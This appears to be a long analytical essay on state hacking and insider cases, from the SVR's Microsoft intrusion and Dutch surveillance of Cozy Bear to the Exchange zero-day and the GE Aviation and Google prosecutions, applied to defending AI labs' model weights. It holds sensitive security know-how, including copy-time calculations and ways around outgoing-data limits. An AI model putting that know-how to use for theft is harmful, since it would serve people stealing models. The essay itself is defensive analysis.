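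Mandia had described the SVR's operators in 2020 as people who "evaporated like ghosts" once detected, but this time they kept going. Microsoft (2024) announced in March that the operators had used information from the stolen emails to reach some of its source code and internal systems, and that some of their activity, such as password spraying, had increased as much as tenfold in February. The emails included passwords and other secrets that customers had sent to Microsoft. CISA's *ED 24-02* (2024) called the theft of federal agencies' correspondence a "grave and unacceptable risk" and ordered the agencies to reset any exposed logins.

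The SVR probably guessed passwords after losing its elaborate backdoor because that was enough to get in, not because its abilities had declined. It was already guessing passwords while it had the backdoor, and Mandia thought it probably had zero-days too. It also had much less reason to leave quietly when it was in Microsoft's network than when it was in FireEye's, because discovery at Microsoft would not expose a secret way into thousands of other networks. The stolen passwords would stop working once their owners changed them, so it made sense to try them quickly.

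The test account the SVR found predated Microsoft's current rules. Microsoft noted that those rules would have required a second login factor on the account if a team had set it up in 2024.

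## Dutch intelligence inside a Russian hacking group

The SVR's hackers have been hacked themselves. In the summer of 2014, more than five years before they tampered with Orion, a hacker from the Dutch intelligence service AIVD got into the network of a university building next to Red Square in Moscow. The people working there belonged to the group that security companies call Cozy Bear or APT29. The journalist Huib Modderkolk revealed the operation in de Volkskrant in January 2018, in the article *Dutch agencies provide crucial intel about Russia's interference in US-elections*.

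The story relies on six anonymous Dutch and American sources, and the AIVD declined to comment. Bershidsky (2018) pointed out that almost all substantial reports on Russia's interference in the 2016 election have the same weakness. American officials had already told the Washington Post that an ally had hacked the Russians' computers and cameras, according to an extract in the Atlantic Council's *It Took ‘Hand to Hand’ Cyber Combat*. Those officials were mostly anonymous too, so the two accounts support each other only if they had different sources.

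### The view from Zoetermeer

The AIVD's team spent weeks preparing, but didn't realise at first what it had broken into. Once inside, it could follow everything the hackers did. About ten of them were usually active, in a room off a hallway. The Dutch also took over the hallway's security camera, which recorded everyone who came and went. At their headquarters in Zoetermeer, they compared pictures of the visitors with those of known Russian spies and concluded that the SVR ran the group.

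This is unusually good evidence, because a known intelligence officer seen walking into the room is much harder to explain away than the clues investigators normally have to rely on to identify hackers. Those clues are the hackers' code, language and working hours, and a careful group can fake all three.

In November 2014 the Dutch saw the group preparing to attack the US State Department with logins it had obtained from several officials. The hackers got into the unclassified part of the department's network. The AIVD and its military counterpart told the NSA's liaison at the American embassy in The Hague, and the NSA opened a direct line to the Dutch in Zoetermeer.

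### The fight at the State Department

Malware on a victim's network gets its instructions from a command-and-control server, a computer the attackers run elsewhere. For about 24 hours, American defenders kept cutting the malware's connection to these servers and the Russians kept setting up new ones. In March 2017, Richard Ledgett, the NSA's deputy director, publicly called it "hand-to-hand combat," according to Defense One's *Once Stealthy, Russian Hackers Now Go Toe to Toe with US Defenders* (2017). An NSA spokesperson confirmed that the fight took place in 2014, not 2015 as early reports had said, according to Nextgov's *NSA Engaged in Massive Battle with Russian Hackers in 2014* (2017).

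The defenders had a large advantage because they could watch the attackers "teeing up new things to do", in Ledgett's words. Ledgett credited this to the NSA's own hackers and other signals intelligence, while de Volkskrant's sources say the Dutch told the Americans where the servers were. Both accounts may be true. The State Department also shut down its unclassified email for a weekend and said it was for maintenance, so that the Russians wouldn't realise they were about to be thrown out.

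Intruders usually leave when someone notices them. Kevin Mandia of FireEye saw Russian hackers stop doing this in about August 2014, at an American agency he didn't name. They knew investigators were watching but stayed, and they spent less time erasing their traces. Axios' *Russia hacked State Dept in 2014 to test US response* (2017) reports one explanation, that Russia wanted a confrontation to see how far the United States would go.

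A simpler explanation is that once defenders have found a piece of malware, leaving doesn't make it secret again, while staying might yield another day of email. The hackers had already suffered most of the loss from exposing their tools, and as far as they knew, each new server was only a small further loss. They didn't know that someone was also watching them in Moscow, and might have behaved differently if they had.

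Even with this view of the attackers, the Americans couldn't contain them. Before losing their access, the Russians used it to email someone at the White House, who followed a link and entered a login on a fake page. The Russians used the login to get into servers holding some of President Obama's email, though not the ones that handled messages from his BlackBerry.

### Stoll's bait

A defender can learn a lot about an intruder without breaking into anyone else's computers. In August 1986, staff at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California noticed that the books in their accounting program didn't balance, because somebody had added an account with no billing address. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how they let the intruder continue for most of the following year and recorded everything.

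The staff attached printers and recorders to the incoming lines, where even an intruder with full control of the computer couldn't detect them. Because the intruder was reading their email, they discussed the case by telephone and sent a few false emails to make the intruder feel safe. If the intruder started copying something sensitive, the staff could add noise to the line to make it look like a bad connection. The US Justice Department still advises victims not to discuss an incident on a compromised system, according to The National Law Review.

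The connections led to Germany, but they were too short for telephone technicians to trace to a particular line. So Stoll's team wrote fictitious memos about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme, and put them in files that only their owner and the system manager could open. The intruder found them and read for more than an hour, which gave the technicians enough time. A few months later, somebody in the United States wrote to ask for documents from a secretary who existed only in those files, which exposed a possible accomplice whom no telephone trace would have found.

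| What the defender learned | Stoll's intruder, 1986–87 | Cozy Bear, from 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and methods | A bug in a text editor, guessed and stolen passwords | New moves while the hackers were preparing them |
| Servers and routes | A defence contractor in Virginia, universities in Bremen and Karlsruhe | The locations of command-and-control servers |
| Working hours | Mostly around noon in California, which is evening in Germany | Arrivals and departures on camera |
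| Targets | About 450 computers, with searches for words such as "nuclear" | The State Department, the White House and the Democratic Party |
| Identities | A telephone line in Germany and a letter-writer in the United States | Visitors' faces |

Some of these losses last much longer than others. The Russians replaced servers within hours in November 2014, and an intelligence service can write new malware in months. But an officer whose face is on file remains a liability to the service for the rest of their career.

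### The choice between watching and evicting

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Best Practices for Victim Response and Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2018) leaves the victim's administrator to decide whether to block an intruder at once or let the access continue in order to learn its source and extent.

Stoll's main argument for watching was that the lab couldn't be sure of getting the intruder out. On one system, programs the intruder had hidden still gave full control almost a year later, after the original hole had been patched. Shutting the intruder out of Berkeley would also have left other targets exposed, and few of them were paying attention. Of the hundreds of sites where the intruder tried to log in, only five contacted Stoll's team.

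Theft can continue while an intelligence service watches the thieves. The Dutch saw the group attack the Democratic Party in 2015 and warned the Americans. Yet the hackers could move freely through the Democratic National Committee's network for nearly seven months before its top officials heard about it, a delay that The New York Times' *The Perfect Weapon* (2016) attributes to the FBI's low-key approach. Nobody seems to have deliberately left the hackers in place to watch them, but the effect on the victim was the same. A lab could be in the same position, with a friendly government knowing about an intruder for months before anyone who runs the lab's network does.

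An intruder who discovers the surveillance can also mislead the defender by leaving false clues or pretending to be interested in the wrong things. Stoll's team had fooled its intruder with just a few emails. There is no public sign that Cozy Bear did this to the Dutch, though there wouldn't be one if the deception had succeeded.

Finally, the defender can lose its source by using it or talking about it. De Volkskrant reports that American intelligence services leaked that a "western ally" had remarkable access, to prove that Russia had interfered in the election. Dutch officials were furious, and some felt betrayed. The Americans had sent them cake and flowers and, in return for the access, given them technology and intelligence, probably including material from the hacked phones of senior Russian intelligence officers.

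The Dutch may already have lost this source when the Washington Post published the leaked details in April 2017. Their access lasted between one and two and a half years, so it had probably ended by early that year, perhaps because of something as ordinary as a new firewall. But the leak gave Russia reason to check its cameras and made the Dutch much more cautious about sharing intelligence. The next warning about an American target may therefore come later or not at all.

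### Stealing from other spies

*Walking in your enemy's shadow* (Guerrero-Saade and Raiu, 2017) uses the term "fourth-party collection" for taking what a foreign service is collecting. A service with access to internet cables can do this passively, by copying stolen data on its way to the attackers and decrypting it. Otherwise, it can break into the attackers' command-and-control server and leave an implant there. The implant can copy incoming files, record what the operators do, collect their exploits, and tag a stolen document so that it reports back when someone opens it. Israel reportedly benefited in a similar way when it saw Russian searches from inside Kaspersky.

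This is easier than it sounds, because hackers are often as careless with their own servers as their victims are. The two researchers, who worked at Kaspersky, describe a backdoor on a server belonging to a group called NetTraveler. The group already controlled the server and didn't need a backdoor, so someone else had probably installed it. On a website used by another group, Crouching Yeti, someone had altered the hackers' login page to load an invisible image from an address in China. Loading the image would have revealed where the hackers were logging in from. Whoever added it probably used a Chinese address to mislead the hackers if they noticed.

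False trails like this make attribution harder. Kaspersky's researchers once mistook two groups for one because both had used the same hacked website. An intelligence service that steals another's tools can go further and make its own attacks look like the other service's work.

Fourth-party collection lets an intelligence service take an AI lab's model weights from another service that has already stolen them. If the first service copies the weights to a poorly guarded server, the second can take them from there without facing the lab's defences or using up an exploit against the lab, and the lab cannot see the second theft.

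But attracting several spy services can also help a defender. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu recall a computer in the Middle East valuable enough that at least six sophisticated groups had implants on it at once. Kaspersky discovered the Equation group by investigating that computer. A service that breaks into a frontier lab runs a similar risk, however careful it is, because a clumsier one may already be there and attract investigators.

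Guerrero-Saade and Raiu also doubt that intelligence services will often use what they learn this way for defence. An agency that cares more about collecting intelligence than protecting networks will let an intrusion continue rather than reveal its own access. The Dutch did warn the Americans, but the United States was a close ally whose government was under attack, and a private company has less claim to such a warning.

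### What a lab can do

A lab in the United States can lawfully do most of what Stoll did. According to the Justice Department's guidance, a 2015 law lets companies monitor their own networks for security purposes even where other laws would forbid it. They can normally record an intruder's communications with the servers under attack. The law also protects them from lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack with the government or one another. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that these protections were due to expire on 11 December 2026 under a stopgap measure. Banks, utilities and other industries wanted Congress to extend them to 2035.

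Decoys are inexpensive and suit a lab well. The lab can create an administrator account that no employee ever uses, so that any login to it triggers an alarm. It can also store a file of useless numbers with the name and size of a new model's weights. If the lab limits outgoing data, a thief could spend months copying the file and would then have to run the model to be sure it was worthless.

Breaking into an attacker's server, or "hacking back", is "generally unlawful" under American computer-crime law, a Justice Department official said in Defense Daily. A lab can give the server's address to the FBI, but only a government can lawfully authorise breaking into it, take over a camera in Moscow, or lure an officer abroad to be arrested, as American investigators did with a Chinese officer pursuing GE Aviation's technology.

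The harder problem is that weights are a very bad thing to leave within an intruder's reach. When a spy is reading email, another day of watching costs roughly another day's email. With weights, the lab may lose everything of value in a single successful copy. If $Y$ is the value of what the lab would learn in a day, $h$ the chance that the thief completes the copy that day, and $W$ the value of the weights, watching for another day makes sense only if

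$$Y > hW.$$

If the weights are worth $1 billion and the chance of losing them is 1% (both invented figures), the lab would have to learn something worth $10 million from the day. The lab would also take nearly all the risk, while much of the benefit would go to others, because a foreign intelligence officer's name is valuable to a government and to the officer's future targets.

A limit on outgoing data makes watching safer. At the illustrative limit of 200 kilobytes a second, a thief can take about 17 gigabytes a day, which is less than 1% of a two-terabyte file, or about 6% in a week. Those figures hold only if the limit works and the thief has no other way to get the data out, and a lab that has just discovered an intruder can't be sure of either. It makes more sense to watch intruders while they are in the office network or busy with decoys, and to disconnect the real weights as soon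 as anyone gets near them. If the thief already has a complete copy, watching becomes much less risky again, at least until the lab has a new model to protect.

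## Loud intrusions that accepted detection, from Exchange Server to SharePoint

Most of the intruders described so far worked hard to stay hidden, but the hackers who attacked Microsoft Exchange in the last days of February 2021 did not. Within days, they had put backdoors on tens of thousands of servers running Exchange, the software many organisations use to run their own email. That was far too many to go unnoticed. This kind of operation, called a smash-and-grab, takes what it can quickly and accepts detection. An AI lab that relies on spies being afraid of getting caught has no protection against it.

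### Two discoveries of the same flaw

DEVCORE, a Taiwanese security company, spent the autumn of 2020 looking for flaws in Exchange. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, DEVCORE found the most important one on 10 December. By 27 December it had shown that the flaw gave an outsider an administrator's powers, and on 30 December it found a second flaw, which let an attacker write files anywhere on the server. It reported both to Microsoft on 5 January 2021.

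Attackers were already using the first vulnerability, and Volexity's *Operation Exchange Marauder* (2021) dates the earliest known attacks to 3 January. The American security company was monitoring two customers' networks when it noticed their mail servers sending large amounts of data to addresses that didn't seem to belong to real users. The servers' logs showed someone sending commands to image and font files, which should never receive any. Volexity suspected a backdoor and copied the servers' memory, but found that the intruders hadn't installed one. They were sending requests that the server treated as its own, so they didn't need a password. They needed to know little more than which server to attack and whose mail they wanted. They had copied several people's entire mailboxes.

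Two teams had the same flaw within a month, which is suspicious because it had been in Exchange for more than ten years and, by the figures Axelrod and Iliev cite, independent rediscovery is rare. SentinelLABS's *China's Covert Capabilities* discusses several ways Chinese intelligence could have stolen the research, including a source inside Microsoft and an operation against DEVCORE's lead researcher, who goes by Orange Tsai. A source at Microsoft can't explain attacks on 3 January if Microsoft received DEVCORE's report on the 5th. Breaking Defense dates the report to December, but the more detailed timelines all date it to January. DEVCORE said nobody had hacked it. The attackers may also have found the flaw long before DEVCORE did, since Unit 42 warns that a lack of evidence of earlier attacks doesn't mean there were none.

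Wherever the exploit came from, it had limited time left after 5 January. The attackers could no longer protect it by staying hidden, because someone unconnected to them had told Microsoft about the flaw.

### From a few mailboxes to every server

Microsoft took eight weeks to release a patch. On 2 February, Volexity told Microsoft about the attacks. Dubex, a Danish security company, had reported related attacks on its clients on 27 January. Those clients' servers had web shells, small scripts that let an intruder run commands on a server by visiting a web page. A web shell keeps working after the owner patches the flaw that let the intruder in.

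The table combines timelines from Unit 42, SentinelLABS, KrebsOnSecurity (2021) and ESET's *Exchange servers under siege* (2021). Tick, LuckyMouse, Calypso, Winnti and Tonto Team are established spying groups.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 February | Microsoft tells DEVCORE that it plans to release the patch on 9 March |
| 23 February | Microsoft gives security partners code that demonstrates the attack |
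| 26–27 February | Targeted attacks turn into a worldwide scan for vulnerable servers |
| 27 February | Microsoft tells DEVCORE that the patch is almost ready |
| 28 February | Tick breaks into an IT company in East Asia |
| 1 March | LuckyMouse and Calypso break into government mail servers |
| 2 March | Winnti breaks into two companies; hours later Microsoft releases the patch, a week early |
| 3 March | Tonto Team joins in; attackers are breaking into thousands more servers every hour |
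| 5 March | Criminals who mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers arrive |
| 10 March | Someone publishes a working exploit on GitHub, and Microsoft takes it down |
| 12 March | 82,000 servers still lack the patch |

In *HAFNIUM targeting Exchange Servers with 0-day exploits* (2021), published with the patch, Microsoft attributed the attacks to a group it called Hafnium. Microsoft was highly confident that the group was state-sponsored and worked from China. The group's usual targets were American and included infectious-disease researchers, law firms and defence contractors. Microsoft described the attacks as "limited and targeted", which had been true for most of January and February but had stopped being true several days before publication.

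Nobody has a reliable count of the victims. ESET found web shells on more than 5,000 servers in over 115 countries, but it could only detect them on servers running its own products. KrebsOnSecurity reported at least 30,000 victim organisations in the United States and hundreds of thousands worldwide. The Nation Thailand's *U.S., allies accuse China of hacking Microsoft and condoning other cyberattacks* gives about 140,000 servers, and The Next Web's *US and allies blame China for Microsoft Exchange cyberattacks* (2021) gives more than 250,000. That last figure would be more than half of the 400,000 Exchange servers that Microsoft estimated existed worldwide. Greig's *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese ‘Hafnium’ hacker* (2026) cites an FBI count for Hafnium alone of over 12,700 American victim organisations, out of 60,000 that the group targeted.

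### Why the hackers stopped hiding

The simplest explanation is that the attackers expected the patch. Schneier, in *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack*, argues that they either knew or guessed that their exploits would soon be worthless. Low persistence favours early use, and a flaw that the vendor will fix next week is an extreme case, because attackers lose almost nothing by exposing it. The web shells fit this explanation well. By installing them everywhere, the attackers gained access that would outlast the exploit, and they could decide later which servers were worth robbing.

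They could have guessed from two public warnings. On 5 January the researcher Orange Tsai tweeted about reporting a flaw that was probably the most serious of their career. On 29 January the security company Trend Micro wrote publicly about web shells on Exchange servers, though it blamed an older flaw.

But there are also signs of a leak. On 23 February, Microsoft gave the code to about 80 companies that get early warning of flaws so that their products can block attacks. The worldwide scan began three days later. Help Net Security's *As attacks on Exchange servers escalate, Microsoft investigates potential PoC exploit leak* cites a Wall Street Journal report that some tools in the second wave resembled Microsoft's code. ESET rules out the usual explanation, that attackers worked out the flaw by studying the patch, because several groups were using the flaw before the patch existed.

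Unit 42 adds a smaller clue. One of the web shells that attackers installed on 28 February had the password "orange". Orange Tsai later joked that nobody had guessed the January tweet was about Exchange, so an attacker who made the connection before 2 March probably had inside information. The attacker may also have chosen the word for an unrelated reason. Microsoft said it had no indication of a leak from inside the company, which leaves its partners as the possible source.

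A leak would also explain why so many groups attacked at once. ESET identified four known groups that had the exploit before the patch, and Unit 42 found six web-shell passwords in the same few days. Packet Storm's *Vexing Mystery Surrounds 0 Day Attacks On Exchange Servers* also reports three groups of attacks that FireEye had been tracking since January, though some of these may be the work of the same hackers under other names. ESET also warns that some groups may have taken over web shells others had installed.

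The groups may instead have got the exploit from one another or from the Chinese state. Three of them, Winnti, Tick and Tonto Team, already shared ShadowPad, a backdoor that only Winnti had used until the end of 2019. The Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* describes the case against Xu Zewei, a contractor who allegedly worked on the Hafnium attacks for the Shanghai bureau of China's Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors say that on 28 February Xu reported successful break-ins to an officer of the bureau, who told him to get a list of others from a second officer. If that is right, the bureau was tracking more than one team's work during the rush.

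When groups share an exploit, they lose the reason for restraint, as NSO's customers did. Once Tick and LuckyMouse were using the exploit, Hafnium could not have kept it secret by using it sparingly. But sharing alone explains the timing only if the exploit also reached the other groups in that last week of February.

The hackers may also have had little fear of being named. In July 2021 the White House's *The United States, Joined by Allies and Partners, Attributes Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021) stated with "a high degree of confidence" that hackers affiliated with the ministry were responsible. They had broken into tens of thousands of computers and networks before the patch came out. The European Union condemned malicious activity from China, and NATO expressed solidarity with the members that had blamed China. China denied responsibility. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that the accusation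 came without sanctions or any other punishment.

The United States, Britain and the EU jointly condemned Chinese hacking, which SentinelLABS says they had never done before. The EU needs unanimity for such statements, and China had until then persuaded one member state to block them. But it was China's diplomats who had to deal with the condemnation, while some of the people choosing which servers to attack were contractors, who according to the Justice Department hacked widely and sold whatever they could. Xu was arrested for the hacking more than four years later, while on holiday in Milan.

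The hackers had little fear of blame, which helps explain why they didn't hold back. It can't explain why they changed their behavior, because they had no more to fear in January, when they were quietly copying mailboxes. By late February, the exploit had little time left before it was patched, so the coming patch best explains the timing, whether the hackers heard about it or guessed.

SentinelLABS argues that Hafnium never changed, and that people wrongly blame it for what less capable groups did with the same flaws. The American government disagrees and puts Xu's work "at the forefront" of the mass campaign. Volexity saw several operators with different tools, which fits either account. If SentinelLABS is right, Hafnium lost control of its exploit to groups that didn't mind being seen, but didn't accept detection itself. A lab could be harmed just as easily that way.

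### Barracuda and SharePoint

Suspected Chinese spies reacted differently when Barracuda, an American security company, exposed them in 2023. They had been using an unpatched flaw in its Email Security Gateway, a device that filters an organisation's email. When Barracuda found and patched the flaw, they changed their malware and took further steps to keep their access to the victims they cared about, so that patching or cleaning a device might not remove them. Barracuda told customers to replace hacked devices.

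In the Exchange case, the attackers rushed to break into any vulnerable server before the patch came out. The Barracuda intruders waited until they were exposed, then worked to keep the access they already had. Both groups tried to save what they had gained from a flaw they could no longer rely on. The dangerous time for the defender is therefore the period around a discovery, when the intruder knows that the way in is closing or has just closed.

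The July 2025 attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents inside an organisation, looked much more like the Exchange attacks. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws* reports that a researcher named Dinh Ho Anh Khoa demonstrated the main flaw at a hacking contest in Berlin in May and won $100,000 for reporting it. Microsoft released its first patch in early July, taking about as long after the report as it had in 2021. Attackers began probing servers on 7 July, hours after some of Microsoft's security partners had received the details. Microsoft blamed two groups with links to China, which it calls Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, and again investigated whether a partner had leaked the details.

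Two such coincidences make a leak from the partner programme considerably more likely than one, which could be luck. They also suggest a weakness in the idea of burning a state's tools. A defender burns an exploit by reporting the flaw to the software's maker, but the report can start a race to use the flaw before it is patched, and it may give the exploit to states that didn't have it.

The SharePoint patch was also incomplete. Attackers found ways around it, and the attacks spread to servers whose owners had installed it. An exploit isn't fully burned until a working fix exists, and by then attackers may have used it for several more weeks.

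| | Exchange, 2021 | Barracuda, 2023 | SharePoint, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the intruders became more aggressive | Days before the patch | After exposure | Around the first patch |
| What they tried to gain | Web shells that would outlast the patch | Continued access to chosen victims | Access before a complete fix |
| Why the patch wasn't enough | It left the web shells in place | It left the intruders in place | It didn't fully close the flaws |

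Patching was not enough in the Exchange case either. Hundreds of web shells were still on American servers at the end of March 2021, so the Justice Department got a court's permission to remove them from other people's computers.

### Copying the weights before anyone can react

A thief who wants model weights has even less reason than the Exchange hackers to worry about being detected afterwards. The hackers needed their web shells to survive so they could keep reading new email, but a thief needs only one complete copy of the weights. The thief may still lose an exploit if detected, but that won't stop the theft if the flaw is about to be patched or the state thinks the model is worth more than the exploit.

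What matters is whether the lab can react before the copy is complete. The two-terabyte file from the earlier examples contains $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits. Through a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second, copying it takes

$$\frac{1.6 \times 10^{13}\ \text{bits}}{10^{9}\ \text{bits per second}} = 16{,}000\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 4.4 hours. A thief who starts at midnight has finished before half past four in the morning. At 10 megabits per second the same copy takes about 18.5 days.

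Suppose the lab is equally likely to discover and stop the transfer on any given day. If the lab takes $D$ days on average to do so and the copy takes $t$ days, the thief finishes with probability $e^{-t/D}$. The table shows the results for a quick lab and a slow one, using invented values of $D$. The last row uses the earlier limit of 200 kilobytes per second.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Thief's chance if the lab takes 5 days on average | Thief's chance if it takes 50 |
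|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 96% | 99.6% |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 69% | 96% |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 2.5% | 69% |
| 1.6 megabits per second | 116 days | Under one in a billion | 10% |

Only the ratio of $t$ to $D$ matters, so reacting ten times faster helps as much as making the limit ten times tighter. The past cases suggest that both columns are realistic. Volexity detected the Exchange attacks by noticing the outgoing data, three days after the first attacks it could later trace. At 10 megabits per second, a thief would have had about 16% of the weights by then. Microsoft took about seven weeks to find the SVR in its email in 2024, more than twice the time needed for a full copy.

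At 1 gigabit per second, a human team probably couldn't respond fast enough. The lab would need a system that cuts the connection automatically, and would have to trust it enough to let it interrupt real work. The formula also leaves out the fact that a fast transfer is easier to spot than a slow one. A limit prevents fast transfers, and a thief who slows down further to avoid attention needs even longer.

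A lab should account for ways around a limit when it calculates how long a theft would take. If it keeps the same weights in ten data centres, each with its own 10-megabit limit, a thief inside all ten can take a different tenth from each and finish in under two days. A thief who can run programs next to the weights can also store each number less precisely before sending it. Using half a byte per parameter instead of two would shrink the file to a quarter of its size and cut the transfer time from 18.5 days to under five. The copy would be somewhat worse, but probably still well worth having.

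The biggest difficulty with limiting outgoing data is that a popular model has to send out a lot of it. If each user receives 200 bytes of text per second, a 10-megabit connection can serve only 6,250 people at once. A lab with millions of users needs a far larger connection, and a thief could hide stolen weights in the traffic. Brundage suggests letting through only approved kinds of queries and responses, up to a certain volume each day, and reviewing anything else. The servers holding the weights could then send many short answers but never a large file. This system is harder to build than a slow cable, and a thief might still disguise pieces of the weights as answers. A model used only by the lab's own researchers doesn't have to send out so much data, so a strict limit is most practical before release, when the weights may also be most valuable to a rival.

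An intruder who learns that a patch is coming, or that the lab has noticed something, may start copying the weights at full speed. A lab that finds a flaw in the systems around its weights should therefore tighten or cut the outgoing connection before it installs the patch, resets passwords or does anything else the intruder might notice.

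## Recruited and planted insiders at GE Aviation, Google and the AI labs

An employee who can already reach the model weights doesn't need an exploit, and no patch will remove that access. An intelligence service that wants such a person has to find someone suitable, work out what might persuade them, and assign an officer to handle them. This can take years, though it needn't cost much. The main risk to the service is that the insider talks. A defender can learn which flaw a captured exploit uses, but an insider who cooperates can reveal who recruited them, what the recruiter wanted and how the payments worked, and the defender can keep writing to the recruiter in the insider's name.

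RAND's five human routes to the weights carry this risk to different degrees. The examples and costs in the table are illustrations.

| Route | Example at an AI lab | What the state loses if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery or persuasion | An officer pays an engineer for files | The officer's cover, if the engineer reports the approach |
| Extortion | An officer threatens an engineer's relatives | The same, and the engineer has a strong motive to help investigators |
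| A placed candidate | The service prepares someone to apply for a job | A trained person and years of preparation |
| Pressure on the organisation | A government makes market access depend on sharing technology | Its anonymity, since the company knows who is asking |
| Approved access | A supplier misuses its login | The supplier's contract and its usefulness as cover |

### The approach to a GE engineer

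In the best-documented case, American investigators lured a Chinese officer, Xu Yanjun, to Belgium. Xu, who is not the contractor Xu Zewei from the Exchange case, joined China's Ministry of State Security in 2003. He became a deputy division director in its Jiangsu branch, where his job was to get foreign aviation technology.

*United States v. Xu* (2024), the Sixth Circuit appeals court ruling that upheld Xu's conviction, describes his method. From 2013, Xu and his colleagues invited engineers from foreign companies to give talks in China, paying their travel costs and a fee. Before each visit, Chinese aviation experts met Xu to learn which technology he wanted. Afterwards they assessed what he had obtained and suggested follow-up requests. Xu called himself Qu Hui and claimed to work for a provincial science association. While the ministry took its guests to dinner, Xu and other officers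 hacked or copied the computers in their hotel rooms, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*.

In March 2017 a university official in Nanjing, Chen Feng, used LinkedIn to invite David Zheng to speak there. Zheng worked on GE Aviation's composite fan blades, part of an engine module that no other company had managed to duplicate. He replied that he couldn't share GE's proprietary information, but he didn't tell GE about the invitation. Before the trip he copied five export-controlled training files to his own computer without permission. In Nanjing, Chen introduced him to "Qu Hui" and gave him $3,500, which Zheng understood came from Xu.

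### How the FBI took over the contact

American officials found Zheng carrying thousands of dollars in cash on his way home. In SpyCast's interview *Tricked and Extradited* (2026), the FBI agent Bradley Hull says he and a colleague questioned Zheng for nearly eight hours in November 2017 before Zheng admitted that some of what he had done was illegal. Prosecutors agreed not to charge Zheng if he cooperated and never worked in aviation again.

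Hull's team wrote branching scripts in English and Mandarin so Zheng could answer messages late at night without an agent beside him. The team had him offer to give another talk during Chinese New Year, when Chen would be away. Chen passed him on to Xu, as the FBI had hoped. The FBI had obtained years of Xu's phone backups through a search warrant for his iCloud account. The backups showed that Xu resented his supervisor, so the FBI gave Zheng a difficult boss to complain about. The FBI also used the boss as an excuse whenever it needed to change the plan.

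In January 2018 Xu asked for information about specifications and the design process. With GE's help, the FBI sent him a two-page document that carried a warning about proprietary information. In February he asked for a list of the files on Zheng's work laptop, and later for the laptop itself. The ministry planned to collect it in Amsterdam, keep it for a week and return it in Paris.

The FBI wanted the meeting in Belgium because Belgian law on economic espionage resembles American law, which would help with extradition. Xu had permission to visit the Netherlands and France but not Brussels, and he cursed at the change before eventually agreeing. On 1 April 2018 Belgian police arrested him and a colleague from the ministry near the café where he expected to meet Zheng. They found blank memory cards, $7,000 in envelopes, a laptop and four phones. Somebody remotely wiped one of the phones soon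 after the arrest, which suggests the ministry acted quickly to limit its losses.

### What each side got out of it

By then the ministry had already lost the contents of the iCloud account, which held more than five terabytes of data covering nearly a decade. The data included Xu's official personnel form and a diary in which he recorded meetings with sources and sometimes what he paid them. Xu recorded his sources together in this one diary, unlike the operators of Duqu 2.0, who had kept their victims separate. The FBI counted more than 2,000 contacts on his devices. Many were ordinary acquaintances or Chinese engineers, so not all of them were spies, but Hull says most Western aviation companies had someone on the list. Several engineers and software developers in the United States were later convicted.

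In January 2014, Xu formally registered Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, as an overseas agent. Ji wrote background reports on people the ministry might recruit. In 2016, more than two years after Xu registered him, he joined the US Army under a programme for immigrants with useful skills. He planned to become a citizen and get a top-secret clearance, but he told an undercover FBI agent about his access to military bases, and a jury convicted him in 2022.

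A judge sentenced Xu to 20 years in November 2022. The sentence depended partly on how much harm he had intended, which was hard to estimate because the theft never happened. GE told Hull that losing the laptop would have cost it $1.42 billion in salaries, testing and information. Court officials started from GE's figure of $107 million for developing one engine. The judge arrived at about $50 million by assuming that a Chinese competitor would take 1% of GE's commercial engine business for one year.

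Xu served about a third of the sentence. According to Fox News, President Biden granted clemency to Xu and Ji on 22 November 2024 as part of a swap for three Americans held in China. The Associated Press (2024) reported that China announced the return of at least three citizens, whom it didn't name, and said they had been held for "political purposes". A state that holds foreign prisoners can therefore trade them for its own officers, but the FBI still has the material it copied.

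This was a much heavier loss for Xu's service than an exploit would have been. The service had paid Zheng $3,500 and brought another $7,000 to Brussels, which is trivial next to the price of a Chrome exploit, but it lost an officer with 15 years' experience, along with his records. Other services will seldom suffer such a loss. Hull knew of no other Chinese intelligence officer whom the United States had extradited and tried, and an officer who never leaves China is out of reach. Zheng's case also required GE to cooperate. Hull says many companies that hear about a suspect from the FBI simply fire the person, and so learn nothing from them.

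### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, who had no handler, joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for the data centres that train AI models. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. Ding copied the contents into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

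Google monitored and logged transfers from its network, but took 19 months from Ding's first upload to discover what he was doing. During that time, without telling Google, he accepted investors' money for his own Chinese start-up, Zhisuan, and became involved with another that had offered him about $14,800 a month.

Google had a warning in early December 2023, when it noticed Ding uploading more files from China. He told an investigator that he wanted them as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, and only then searched his earlier activity and found the rest of the files. Google had apparently treated the December uploads as a single breach of the rules, whereas FireEye uncovered the SolarWinds operation by treating one unexplained phone registration as a reason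 to search everything. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit China's government. Prosecutors cited his application to a state-backed talent programme, in which he promised to help China catch up in computing infrastructure. The Justice Department also argued that he meant to help two state-controlled entities.

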